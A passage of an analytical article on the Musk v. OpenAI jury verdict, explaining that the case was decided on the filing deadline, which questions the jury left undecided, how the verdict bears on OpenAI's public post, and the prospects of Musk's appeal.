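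The jury gave no reasons, and some commentators have inferred more from its answer than it supports. The jury may have decided only that Musk should have known enough to sue, though Finet writes that it concluded he was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. None of the questions the jurors answered was about whether Musk had himself proposed a for-profit under his control, though The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) suggests that they accepted OpenAI's argument that he had.

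### The questions the jury skipped

If Musk had sued in time, he would first have had to prove that his donations created a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers called that question a toss-up in March 2025, although she found some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January she said only that a jury could decide it either way, and it remains undecided.

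Musk would then have had to prove a breach. He pointed to the rights Microsoft received in 2023, to Brockman's stake of about $30 billion and Sutskever's of about $7 billion, and to OpenAI's business with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested heavily. OpenAI answered that its foundation was now worth $200 billion, making it one of the richest charities in the world. The foundation's wealth is a strong point against the accusation that OpenAI's leaders stole a charity, but it does not resolve the complaint about openness, because a rich foundation can still own part of a company that keeps its technology secret.

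OpenAI had two fallback defences, laches and unclean hands. Laches applies when a claimant delayed unreasonably and harmed the defendant by doing so. Unclean hands allows a court to refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. The unclean hands defence would have brought Musk's conduct before the jury, perhaps including his attempt to take control of a for-profit OpenAI. A finding on it might have come closer to testing the post's claims than anything the jury decided.

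The jurors also did not answer the question about Microsoft. Musk had to show that Microsoft actually knew about the breach, and he had some evidence. According to notes from an October 2020 meeting, Microsoft executives worried that "we are effectively owning" something, which the judge took to be OpenAI, and chief executive Satya Nadella said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Microsoft's lawyers replied that the company had checked carefully before investing and had found no special conditions on Musk's gifts.

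### What the verdict means for the post

The post's main claim, that Musk agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a for-profit, helped OpenAI's case on timing only indirectly. The time limit for suing could not have started with the 2017 talks, because nobody can sue over a conversion that has not happened, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit subsidiary until March 2019. But the talks made it harder for Musk to say that a for-profit had surprised him, or that he had no reason to ask questions when he heard about one.

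In the post, OpenAI argued about who had wanted a for-profit and who had been honest, but it won in court on the filing deadline. To win on that point, it needed later documents that it had left out of the post, chiefly its messages to Musk in 2018 and 2019 and his own posts of September 2020.

The verdict does not establish that Musk consented to what OpenAI became. A donor can know about a change, object to it and still wait too long to sue. The jurors were also not asked why Musk left the board in February 2018. Several witnesses testified about the struggle for control, and some of their testimony supports the post, but the jury did not have to decide whether to believe them.

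The verdict also did not decide whether anyone had misled Musk. It does not prove OpenAI's claim that "No one ever lied to Elon," because people who have been deceived can still miss a deadline. Nor does it prove that someone did lie to him, because Musk withdrew the claims that would have required an answer. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) lists Brockman's journal among the evidence that did not matter. The journal did not matter to the questions on the verdict form, but it may have affected how much the jurors trusted Brockman.

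### The appeal

Molo reserved the right to appeal as soon as the judge had ruled, and Musk soon announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He wrote that anyone following the case in detail knew that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!"

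He was right that the court had not ruled on the merits, as Goldman (2026) also noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. But the statute of limitations was more than a technicality here. Such deadlines exist partly to prevent trials like this one, in which the jury heard about conversations from nearly nine years earlier and witnesses on both sides relied on memories that suited them.

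Musk also warned that the ruling set a precedent for looting charities, which is very unlikely. A trial court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one depended on what a single donor knew and when. Musk's delay in suing does not stop a state attorney general from enforcing a charitable trust.

The advisory jury could complicate the appeal. Such verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, the law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law for *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), although using a jury can make the result look more legitimate. The Ninth Circuit would therefore be reviewing the judge's own decision. That probably does not help Musk much, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and when he should have known about his claims is largely a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal might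 be difficult, according to the German broadcaster DW. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that she made a legal mistake, for example in explaining the deadline to the jury.

As of early December 2026, the dismissal stands, and there has been no report of a new trial or a Ninth Circuit ruling. OpenAI says on its page about Musk that the court "has affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers normally use that word when an appeals court upholds a lower court's decision, but OpenAI mentions no appeals court and appears to mean that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict in May. OpenAI also says the jury reached its verdict after "carefully weighing all the evidence over a number of weeks". The jurors heard evidence for three weeks, but they deliberated for about two hours and answered only the questions about timing.

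If Musk won on appeal, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back for a decision on the questions the jury skipped. A court might then decide whether he gave his money on the condition that OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. It would be less likely to decide whether Altman and Brockman lied to him, because he dropped the fraud claims.
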